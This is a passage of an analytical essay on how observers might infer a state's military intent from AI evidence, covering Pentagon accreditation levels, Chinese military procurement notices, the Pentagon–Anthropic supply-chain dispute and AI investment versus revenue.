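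Suspicion of this kind can become impossible to disprove if an observer sees publishing a powerful model as reckless, selling it as espionage and restricting it as preparation for war. These choices cannot all be evidence of hostility. Suppose the observer estimates the probability that a state is hostile. By Bayes' rule, the estimates after each possible choice, weighted by the probability of that choice, must average to the estimate before it. If restricting the model would raise the estimate, at least one of the other choices would have to lower it.

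The restriction itself seems to be weak evidence of hostile intent. Suppose that a hostile state's leading company would restrict such a model with probability 0.9, and that a company in any other state would do so with probability 0.8 because it feared misuse. An observer who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the state was hostile would raise that estimate to about 33 per cent. Even that increase may be too large, since it assumes that the company's choice reflects the government's plans.

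An observer could learn more from the list of selected users. Hickey argues that a company's choice of partners, such as a defence ministry, affects how others perceive its intent. An intelligence agency on the list would be strong evidence of military use. What users did with the flaws they found would also matter. An attacker can't use a flaw once it is repaired, so a hostile state that told Chinese software makers about flaws in their products would lose the chance to exploit them. But it could report the minor flaws and keep the most useful ones secret.

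Companies can restrict a model only after they have built it, so the decision to restrict it gives little warning. Chen could name Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber because their developers had announced them, but a government that developed a similar model in its own laboratory could keep the project secret.

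## Do accreditation, classified data and military integration reveal military use?

Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its models have civilian or military users. But an army can't safely put secret files into a public chatbot, so somebody usually has to approve the model, install it on a protected network and connect it to military data. A company with only civilian customers would have little reason to do any of this. A record of these steps should therefore be better evidence of military use than any satellite image, provided an observer can find it.

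### The American route

Accreditation is official approval for a system or supplier to handle military or classified work. The Pentagon accredits cloud services, through which most commercial models reach their users, in two stages. First, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) checks the service and grants a provisional authorisation. Each military programme that wants to use the service must then obtain its own authority to operate, which means a responsible official formally accepts the remaining security risk.

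DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sorts Pentagon information into four impact levels. Level 2 is for information that needs little secrecy, and Level 4 is for sensitive but unclassified information. Level 5 adds protection for more sensitive unclassified work, including some national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The guide covers nothing higher, but officials also speak of Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

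The higher the impact level, the harder it is to find a civilian explanation. A company can host public military information with an approval meant for civilian agencies. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, Level 6 equipment must be physically separate from that of any customer outside the federal government and must form a closed system connected only to SIPRNet, the US military's secret network. Companies don't build such systems for consumers. Other federal agencies may share the equipment, so some users could be civilian officials, but a Level 6 system is still very strong evidence of government security work and strong evidence of military use.

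Getting approval is also a lot of trouble, so a company that persists probably expects to sell to the armed forces. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but Bowne counts its contract law and procurement rules among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

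OpenAI's models show how long this can take. The company released GPT-4o publicly in May 2024. Microsoft's OpenAI service received approval at Levels 4 and 5 that September, according to the Microsoft announcement *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). In January 2025, the news site FedScoop reported that agencies could use GPT-4o in Microsoft's top-secret cloud, about eight months after its public release. DISA approved the service at Level 6 in early February, but the public learned of this only when Microsoft announced it in mid-April, about ten weeks later.

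An observer who waited for a ChatGPT product for soldiers would have waited more than 19 months after OpenAI's models became available in a top-secret cloud. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the portal in early July, but it did not arrive until 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived alongside Grok and with Level 5 approval. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) adds that the launch followed months of security testing.

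It is harder to establish which models are on classified networks now. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. But a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

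In late October, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud providers could get onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study may take 12 months and will consider whether one security approval could serve several parts of the military. The May agreements had evidently not solved the access problem. An outsider knows which companies the Pentagon wants on its classified networks, but not which of their models its staff can use there today.

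### After approval

Approval permits military use but doesn't prove that it has begun. Microsoft (2025) announced top-secret approval for its OpenAI service alongside 25 other products, some of which may have had few users. The later steps are better evidence of use, but most are harder to see. The timings below are partly judgments, because the Pentagon publishes no schedule.

| Step | What the American public may learn | Who can see more | When the public learns |
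|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | The service, the level and often the date | DISA and government customers, who can request the approval letter | Months after the model's public release |
| Classified hosting | Names of companies and networks | Officials and cleared company staff | Sometimes before the model is running, sometimes weeks after |
| Connection to classified data | Very little | The users and the owners of the data | Usually after use has begun, if ever |
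| Fine-tuning on classified data | General plans | Cleared developers | Possibly never |
| Integration into a command or targeting system | The contractor's partners, and later some uses | Commanders and the contractor | Over a year, for much of Claude's role in Maven |
| Operational testing | Occasional audits | Testers and congressional auditors | Sometimes before deployment, often never |
| Training of users | Numbers of users and examples of their work | The units concerned | Months after launch |
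| Exercises | Dates, places and forces | Participants, allies and foreign intelligence services | During the exercise, but the software may stay hidden |

A model can read classified documents it is given, which leaves its weights unchanged, or developers can train it on the documents so that it retains some of their contents. The Decoder, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon has so far allowed only reading. The Pentagon is now discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. It plans to test models on unclassified data first.

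Training a model on classified data would be one of the best signs of military use, because a company could not safely sell the resulting model to the public and so could not explain the training as civilian work. But outsiders would struggle to observe the training, which would happen inside a guarded building. The public knows of the plan only because a defence official described it to a reporter. The absence of such training would offer little reassurance, because commercial models were already helping to analyse targets in Iran when they could read classified data but had not been trained on it.

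Testing is just as hard to follow from outside. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so an audit can occasionally reveal a system before troops depend on it. But the survey covered about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

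The number of trained users is easier to find. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in May and that the total had reached almost 1.7 million by July. A million users are strong evidence that a military has adopted AI, but they reveal very little about what it uses AI for, and fifty specialists using a targeting system might matter more.

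Exercises are the most visible step because foreign ships, satellites and radio receivers can observe them. But observers see aircraft and ships moving, and those movements may look the same whether a staff planned them with a language model or with maps and spreadsheets.

### Approval in a hurry

Accreditation is a sign of military use only if armies follow their own procedures. In a January strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed authorities to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up their purchasing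 so that national security staff would no longer have worse models than the public.

If the Pentagon meets the 30-day target, the months of delay that once gave outsiders some warning will mostly disappear. Accreditation will also reveal less about any particular model, because nearly every leading American model will have it. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* relays a February Reuters report in which an official said the Pentagon was deploying frontier AI "across all classification levels". An analyst in Beijing who already assumes the US military uses every strong American model learns almost nothing when one more gets approval.

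A waiver can remove paperwork, but somebody still has to install the model, connect it to data and teach people to use it. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost two months later than OpenAI expected, even though Hegseth had called for an end to delays in January. So these steps take time, at least in peacetime and for a new platform.

Replacing a model on an existing platform can be much quicker. Hegseth's memo requires modular systems, so that contractors can change one component without rebuilding the rest. Once an army has such a system, with its data connections and trained users, a software update may make it much more capable while giving outsiders hardly any warning.

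Official records can also suggest that a military is not using a model when it is. In early 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products after a contract dispute. Yet Breaking Defense wrote in May that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If that report was right, a rival that relied on the published order would have missed an important user.

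Some of the missing evidence is deliberately kept secret. Hegseth's memo and Trump's memorandum both provide for classified annexes, and agencies may also classify their methods for testing AI. But secrecy is poor evidence that a project is aggressive. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* cites an Air Force notice about high error rates and frequent overclassification, with a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. A secret AI project may be an attack plan, or it may be a spare-parts forecast that an officer classified out of caution.

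### The Chinese route

A Chinese company that wants to do secret military work needs a secrecy qualification, whose grade depends on how sensitive the work is. If its product is in an official catalogue of weapons and important components, it also needs a research and production licence from the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. Military suppliers commonly also have to meet GJB 9001C, a military version of the international quality standard ISO 9001.

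A firm with only civilian customers has little use for these approvals, so they are good evidence that a company does military work or wants to. But they are less specific than DISA's approvals, which authorise a particular cloud service at a particular level. A secrecy qualification and a quality certificate apply to a company or one of its units. A foreign analyst who found that a Chinese AI company held both would know that it could do secret work, but not whether its language model had any part in that work, because the company might be supplying the army with cameras.

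The licence may help even less. The licence catalogue lists weapons and their parts, and the government cut it by more than half in 2018 to let more civilian firms compete. A general-purpose language model probably doesn't need a licence until somebody builds it into a weapon. China's state secrets law also requires classified computer systems to be inspected before they go into service. This inspection roughly corresponds to an American authority to operate, but outsiders can't normally see the result.

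Outside analysts can still find some evidence of military use in public sources. Companies that sell shares often describe their military qualifications in prospectuses and annual reports because investors want this information, although secrecy rules allow companies to disguise their military customers' names. Job advertisements and papers by military researchers give further clues. Analysts can combine these clues, and AI may make this easier. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a related American concern. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, warned that a model given maintenance, supply and deployment records could reveal which units were least ready, even if no single document did.

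Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the analyst. The Chinese approvals mainly screen suppliers, and a military laboratory that downloads a published model doesn't need a supplier. The company that published the model would then have nothing to disclose, so neither its qualifications nor its annual report would reveal the military use. American agencies can download open models too, but their use is more likely to appear in audits, vendor announcements or the press.

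A Chinese analyst studying the United States has a much easier job. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists the eight companies in the May agreements, the networks they will join and the declared purposes, all from one statement on a public website. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) doesn't routinely publish such lists. Much of the American record is public because someone had a reason to publish it. Microsoft wanted customers to know what they could buy, and the GAO works for Congress, which wants to know how the Pentagon spends its money.

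This difference matters most when an observer finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival's army uses a certain model, then searches for a record of it and finds none. Assuming that no trace could appear without military use, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent in a country where such use would leave a visible trace 80 per cent of the time. Where it would leave one only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference. Finding no record of the PLA using a Chinese model is very weak evidence that it doesn't use it.

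A closed government hides harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, so its silence can't raise the estimate above 50 per cent unless it is quieter about military models than about models that soldiers don't use. Both sides could easily misjudge this. Washington could mistake China's silence for a sign of guilt, and Beijing could wrongly conclude that the United States has militarised AI more than China has, only because it can read so much more about American projects.

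### From military use to aims

Even conclusive evidence that a model is running on a military's secret network would show only that the military uses it, not for what purpose. The Department of War says that its agreements with the eight companies will support warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations, the last of which includes ordinary office work. Federal News Network noted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

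The known uses are just as varied. Vincent reports that Pentagon staff can use ChatGPT for travel forms. MeriTalk describes a Pentagon task force that works inside military units and builds tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven. One of its AI agents cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another helped security staff at the football World Cup write incident reports in 90 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. Someone who knew only that soldiers were building agents on Maven could not tell which kind of work the agents were for.

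Peaceful armies also want logistics models, so the likelihood ratio for hostile intent given an army's use of one must be very close to 1. Some other uses are more informative about intent.

Hegseth's memo includes a project to build AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Although a targeting system's purpose is to help destroy things, it is only slightly stronger evidence of aggressive intent than a logistics system, because a country defending itself also has to find the invader's ships and missile launchers. The kind of target it is built to find is better evidence. A system built to find landing craft off a state's own beaches fits defence, while one kept supplied with the locations of a neighbour's airfields and air-defence radars fits an opening attack. Even the second system is not proof, since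 defenders also plan to strike back at the bases from which an attack comes.

Cyber units raise a similar difficulty. A defensive unit looks for flaws in its own country's systems to repair them, and an offensive unit looks for flaws in foreign systems to exploit them. The same model can help both, so knowing which unit has it reveals more about intent than knowing how capable it is. If a rival found an offensive unit's access tools hidden in its own power grid in peacetime, with nothing there worth stealing, it would have fairly good evidence of preparation for coercion or war rather than ordinary espionage. The unit might still plan to use the tools only in retaliation.

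Nuclear command may well be the most dangerous place to use AI, because a false warning could start a nuclear war. But a state that uses AI there to detect incoming missiles faster, or to keep its communications working after an attack, may simply fear losing its ability to retaliate, so these uses would be weak evidence that it intends to strike first.

AI that helps to track another state's missile submarines and mobile launchers is more suspicious. Those weapons protect their owner by being hard to find, and the main military reason to follow them continuously is to be able to destroy them before they fire. A state content with being able to retaliate has less reason to want this than any of the other uses. A frightened government might still want it to limit the damage if war seems unavoidable, but that would probably do little to reassure the rival whose submarines it was tracking.

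Armies count the details that separate these cases, such as target lists and the orders given to a cyber unit, among their most closely guarded secrets. An outsider is far more likely to see the forces that would carry out the plan. If a fleet repeatedly practises landing troops on a defended coast, those exercises are better evidence of what its government is preparing for than the name of the model that drew up the schedule.

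## What do customers and contracts show?

Armies keep their target lists secret, but their software purchases often leave a public record. Even China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has posted thousands of notices naming the companies and universities that won its contracts. In the United States, a dispute over how the military may use one company's models reached two courts, and one ruling describes terms that would normally stay private.

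### Who sells AI to the Chinese military?

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe this is the largest set of its kind in any public study.

They first searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm". They then classified each notice twice, once by checking its title for a second set of keywords and once by asking a small OpenAI model whether the purchase met their definition of AI-related. A person decided the cases where the two classifications disagreed. The definition is broad enough to include drones, virtual-reality trainers and data collection as well as language models, and the title keywords include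 words as common as "data" and "simulation". Some of the notices may therefore be for fairly ordinary computing.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Awards | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | About $750,000 |
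| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | About $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | About $160,000 |

The counts for state-owned companies follow from the study's other totals. Among these 338 suppliers, private firms won nearly half the awards but about a quarter of the disclosed money. Universities and institutes won about a quarter of the awards. Roughly half of those went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, and most of the other winners were civilian universities.

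The purchases were varied. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any private firm, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and another for a decision-support system. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian think tank that tracks Chinese universities' defence links had rated the university low risk.

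A notice like this is close to proof that a supplier does military work, since an army has little reason to announce a contract it never awarded. But the notices are a poor guide to what the PLA buys overall. They leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive ones, and any open-weight models that military laboratories download. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing. The contracts with disclosed values add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The study also did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. If most of them were small private firms, the private share would be higher than the table suggests.

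Trends are uncertain for the same reason. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth. It may have bought more AI or disclosed a larger share of its purchases. It also has a reason to publish fewer notices now that foreigners have shown how much they can learn from them.

Requests for proposals come before contract awards and reveal more about what the buyer wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted systems to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA also wanted to predict social unrest abroad and manipulate how adversaries see events,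 and that many requests set short deadlines.

These requests give an observer some warning because they appear before the system exists, but they are much weaker evidence of hostile intent. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, found the PLA investing in ways to jam and blind American sensors and information networks. Those investments identify the opponent the PLA has in mind. But the PLA would want to blind American sensors whether it planned to invade Taiwan or feared an American attack on the Chinese coast.

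### Why small contracts can matter

American contracts with frontier developers are larger but still small for the companies. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies each signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department.

That is at most $100 million a year on average, which would be 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that took in $10 billion and 0.2 per cent for one that took in $50 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the contract's ceiling, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

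The military's true share of the company's revenue could be lower than this, because the Pentagon may spend less than the contract ceiling. It could also be higher, because the military also uses Claude through partners such as Palantir, and other defence contractors build Claude into their own products. When the Pentagon later banned contractors from using Claude in their work for it, Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

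Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of the model's military value. Commercial customers and investors pay most of the cost of developing AI, as Bowne points out, so an army can get a finished model for a small fraction of its development cost. A contract may also be small because only a few specialists need the model, even if their work is important in a war. Sales may be low because of the procurement rules that Bowne found to be a major obstacle, rather than because the military lacks interest.

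Contracts can also come after military use has begun. Judges in Washington noted in April 2026 that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). An observer who waited for the $200 million contract would have learned of this use about a year after it began.

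The PLA's $535.5 million is the value of actual awards, including many for drones and simulators, while the $800 million is the most that the four American companies could earn. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the United States spends more on military AI.

### What the terms of use allowed

A developer's terms of use might seem a better guide to military use than the price, because they set out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon became public in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 they had fewer restrictions than the terms for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human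 control.

A foreign government can learn more from the permissions than from the bans. A ban on surveillance of Americans does not protect people in other countries. Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons would do little to reassure a rival whose power grid or airfields were at risk.

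The terms were also only a promise by the customer. Once Claude is running on a military network, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might not have known, and a foreign government would have been even less likely to find out.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Hegseth's January memo then required every Pentagon AI contract to allow any lawful use.

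Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes this label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

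Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered the government to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the memo that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

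Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the first was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

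The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority in Washington did not think the second law required a hostile motive. It was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

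The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. Meanwhile, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk.

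Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes much narrower limits, so he may have been referring to the terms for ordinary customers. A foreign analyst who relied on the interview would think Anthropic had refused far more than it did.

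### What a rival could learn from a refusal

Anthropic's refusal shows very little about what the American military can do, because the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks by 1 May and was using Grok in its targeting system by June.

Suppose a state has four suppliers with equally good models, and each has an even chance of refusing a certain military use. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. With eight suppliers, the figure falls to 0.4 per cent. In practice the companies would watch each other, and a government that punished the first to refuse would make the others less likely to follow. Seventeen former officials warned in a court filing that the designation could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling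 Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

A refusal by every capable developer would be more informative, but only if the state could not overrule them. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to drop its terms. A foreign government planning for war would be unwise to assume it can't.

The Pentagon's demand may be a better sign than Anthropic's answer. Its refusal to let a supplier limit its use of AI in autonomous weapons is some evidence about future military use, but much weaker evidence of hostile intent. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to letting a company that supplies critical AI keep control over lawful military uses. A defence ministry that expected to be attacked would have the same objection, since it would not want to discover its supplier's restrictions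 during a missile attack.

US officials might never hear of a similar dispute in China, because a Chinese developer that turned down the PLA would be unlikely to sue the defence ministry and publish the emails.

### Ownership and legal duties

State ownership, which analysts often treat as a warning sign, can be hard to establish. The CSET study relied on what companies said about themselves. It classed iFlytek Digital as having no state ties because the firm reported none, although iFlytek executives were among its owners and iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues think many other firms in the same category almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

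Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in that category, had received large investments from two regional governments, and its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute. The company sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale and the flights are far better evidence of military use than the investments, because regional governments in China also invest in firms that make nothing for the military.

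Legal duties are even less informative. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, so any Chinese AI company could be required to help. But Hegseth's threat shows that American officials also believe they can compel a developer. The US government has other influence over companies. It became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Harris and Cho report that it briefly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

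If peaceful and hostile states can both call on their largest companies in an emergency, a state's ability to do so has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of hostile intent. Suppose the analyst looking at Ulanqab learned for certain that ByteDance owned the chips there. The Chinese government could probably obtain ByteDance's help, but the US government could probably obtain help from the companies in Memphis too, so the analyst could not infer either government's intentions from this access.

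Ownership and law may still affect how quickly a state could turn civilian AI to military use. Anthropic could refuse a government demand, sue and keep selling to everyone else, while a company whose main shareholder is the state might have to comply within days. That difference matters to a rival estimating how much warning it would get. It could also mislead the rival about intent, because a peaceful government with tight control over its companies would look more threatening than an aggressive one that had to bargain with them.

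A company that turned away paying commercial customers to free its chips and engineers for the army would be much more suspicious. It would be giving up revenue that a purely commercial company would want, so an observer would have good reason to think the state had asked it to. Even then, the state might be either preparing to attack or expecting to be attacked.

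## Does AI spending beyond commercial demand reveal strategic intent?

A company that turns away paying customers looks suspicious because its behaviour makes no commercial sense. Similarly, if a state and its companies build far more AI capacity than paying customers could ever justify, an observer might conclude that the excess must serve another purpose, probably a military one.

Comparing AI spending with commercial demand is an attractive way to judge intent because it needs no secret intelligence. Companies publish what they invest and much of what they earn, so an analyst could compare the two. A large gap would remove the commercial explanation that made data centres weak evidence of hostile intent.

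### The uranium comparison

Inferring intent from production beyond civilian demand works quite well for uranium. In April 2021 Iran began producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent uranium-235. Its only working power reactor, at Bushehr, needed less than 5 per cent, and a research reactor in Tehran needed just under 20 per cent. A bomb typically uses about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 per cent. Iran said it wanted the material for medical isotopes, but the IAEA pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

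Engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how much fuel it needs and how enriched the fuel must be. This gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on what the owner hopes to sell in five years.

Iran could explain the amount of uranium it enriched more easily than the level it enriched it to. Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor, but Iran could say it made low-enriched uranium as insurance against a Russian cut-off, or to fuel reactors it had yet to build. It had no comparably good explanation for enriching uranium to 60 per cent. With AI spending, an observer has only an amount to go on, because there is no level of computing at which civilian uses stop and military ones begin.

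Civilian computing needs can also change quickly. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). If it succeeds, it could serve the same users at a tenth of the cost, or ten times as many users at the same cost. An analyst estimating how much computing Meta needed would have to guess which it would do.

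Iran's excess uranium was strong evidence that it wanted the option of a bomb, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to build or use one. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Iran may have wanted the stockpile partly as a bargaining chip.

### How much revenue would the spending need?

A simple calculation can stand in for the missing benchmark. Suppose that a company invests *K* dollars in equipment that lasts *L* years. The equipment loses *K*/*L* of its value each year, which accountants call depreciation. If depreciation is the only cost, and the company wants to keep a share *m* of its revenue as gross margin, then:

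needed yearly revenue = K / (L × (1 − m))

For *K*, Fitzgerald adds up the 2026 investment plans of the four largest American spenders. As of October, Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, and the examples here use the midpoint, $730 billion. With a margin of 50 per cent, the companies would need $292 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts five years, and about $487 billion if it lasts three.

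Nobody knows the right lifetime to assume. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres that last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies had the same mix and the buildings lasted 20 years, the revenue needed would fall to about $184 billion. But chips can become uneconomic long before they stop working, because newer ones do more for the same electricity, so a sceptic could reasonably assume a lifetime of three years.

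It is also unclear what revenue to compare this with. Anthropic's figures come from a filing with the American financial regulator, summarised in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI has not listed its shares, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives more recent figures. The cloud revenues come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German article for investors.

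| Revenue | Reported figure | Yearly rate | How reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $68 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $40 billion | Unconfirmed, and the company declined to comment |
| OpenAI, end of September | Close to $50 billion, annualised | $50 billion | Public statement by its chief financial officer |
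| OpenAI, end of November | $50 billion, annualised | $50 billion | Unconfirmed, from unnamed people |
| Amazon's cloud business, July–September | $46 billion | $184 billion | Company figure, but it covers all cloud services |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud, latest quarter | $33.2 billion | $133 billion | Company figure, but it covers all cloud services |

Anthropic and OpenAI together therefore earn about $118 billion a year. Even that sum is rough, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Subtracting it from the needed revenue gives the apparent excess:

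| Assumptions (illustrative, K = $730 billion) | Needed yearly revenue | Needed revenue beyond $118 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's mix of equipment and buildings, no margin | $92 billion | None |
| Alphabet's mix, 50% margin | $184 billion | $66 billion |
| Five years, 50% margin | $292 billion | $174 billion |
| Three years, 50% margin | $487 billion | $369 billion |
| Three years, 70% margin | $811 billion | $693 billion |

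Estimates of AI spending beyond commercial demand range from nothing to almost $700 billion a year, depending entirely on assumptions about accounting and profit. An analyst could choose the assumption that fits their existing view of the United States, such as the three-year assumption if they already suspected it or Alphabet's mix if they didn't.

Other simplifications bias the answer in both directions. The calculation leaves out, for example, the cost of electricity, staff and equipment that the companies bought in earlier years. Electricity may matter less than expected. Irene and Nick's article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate that it makes up only about 5 per cent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years.

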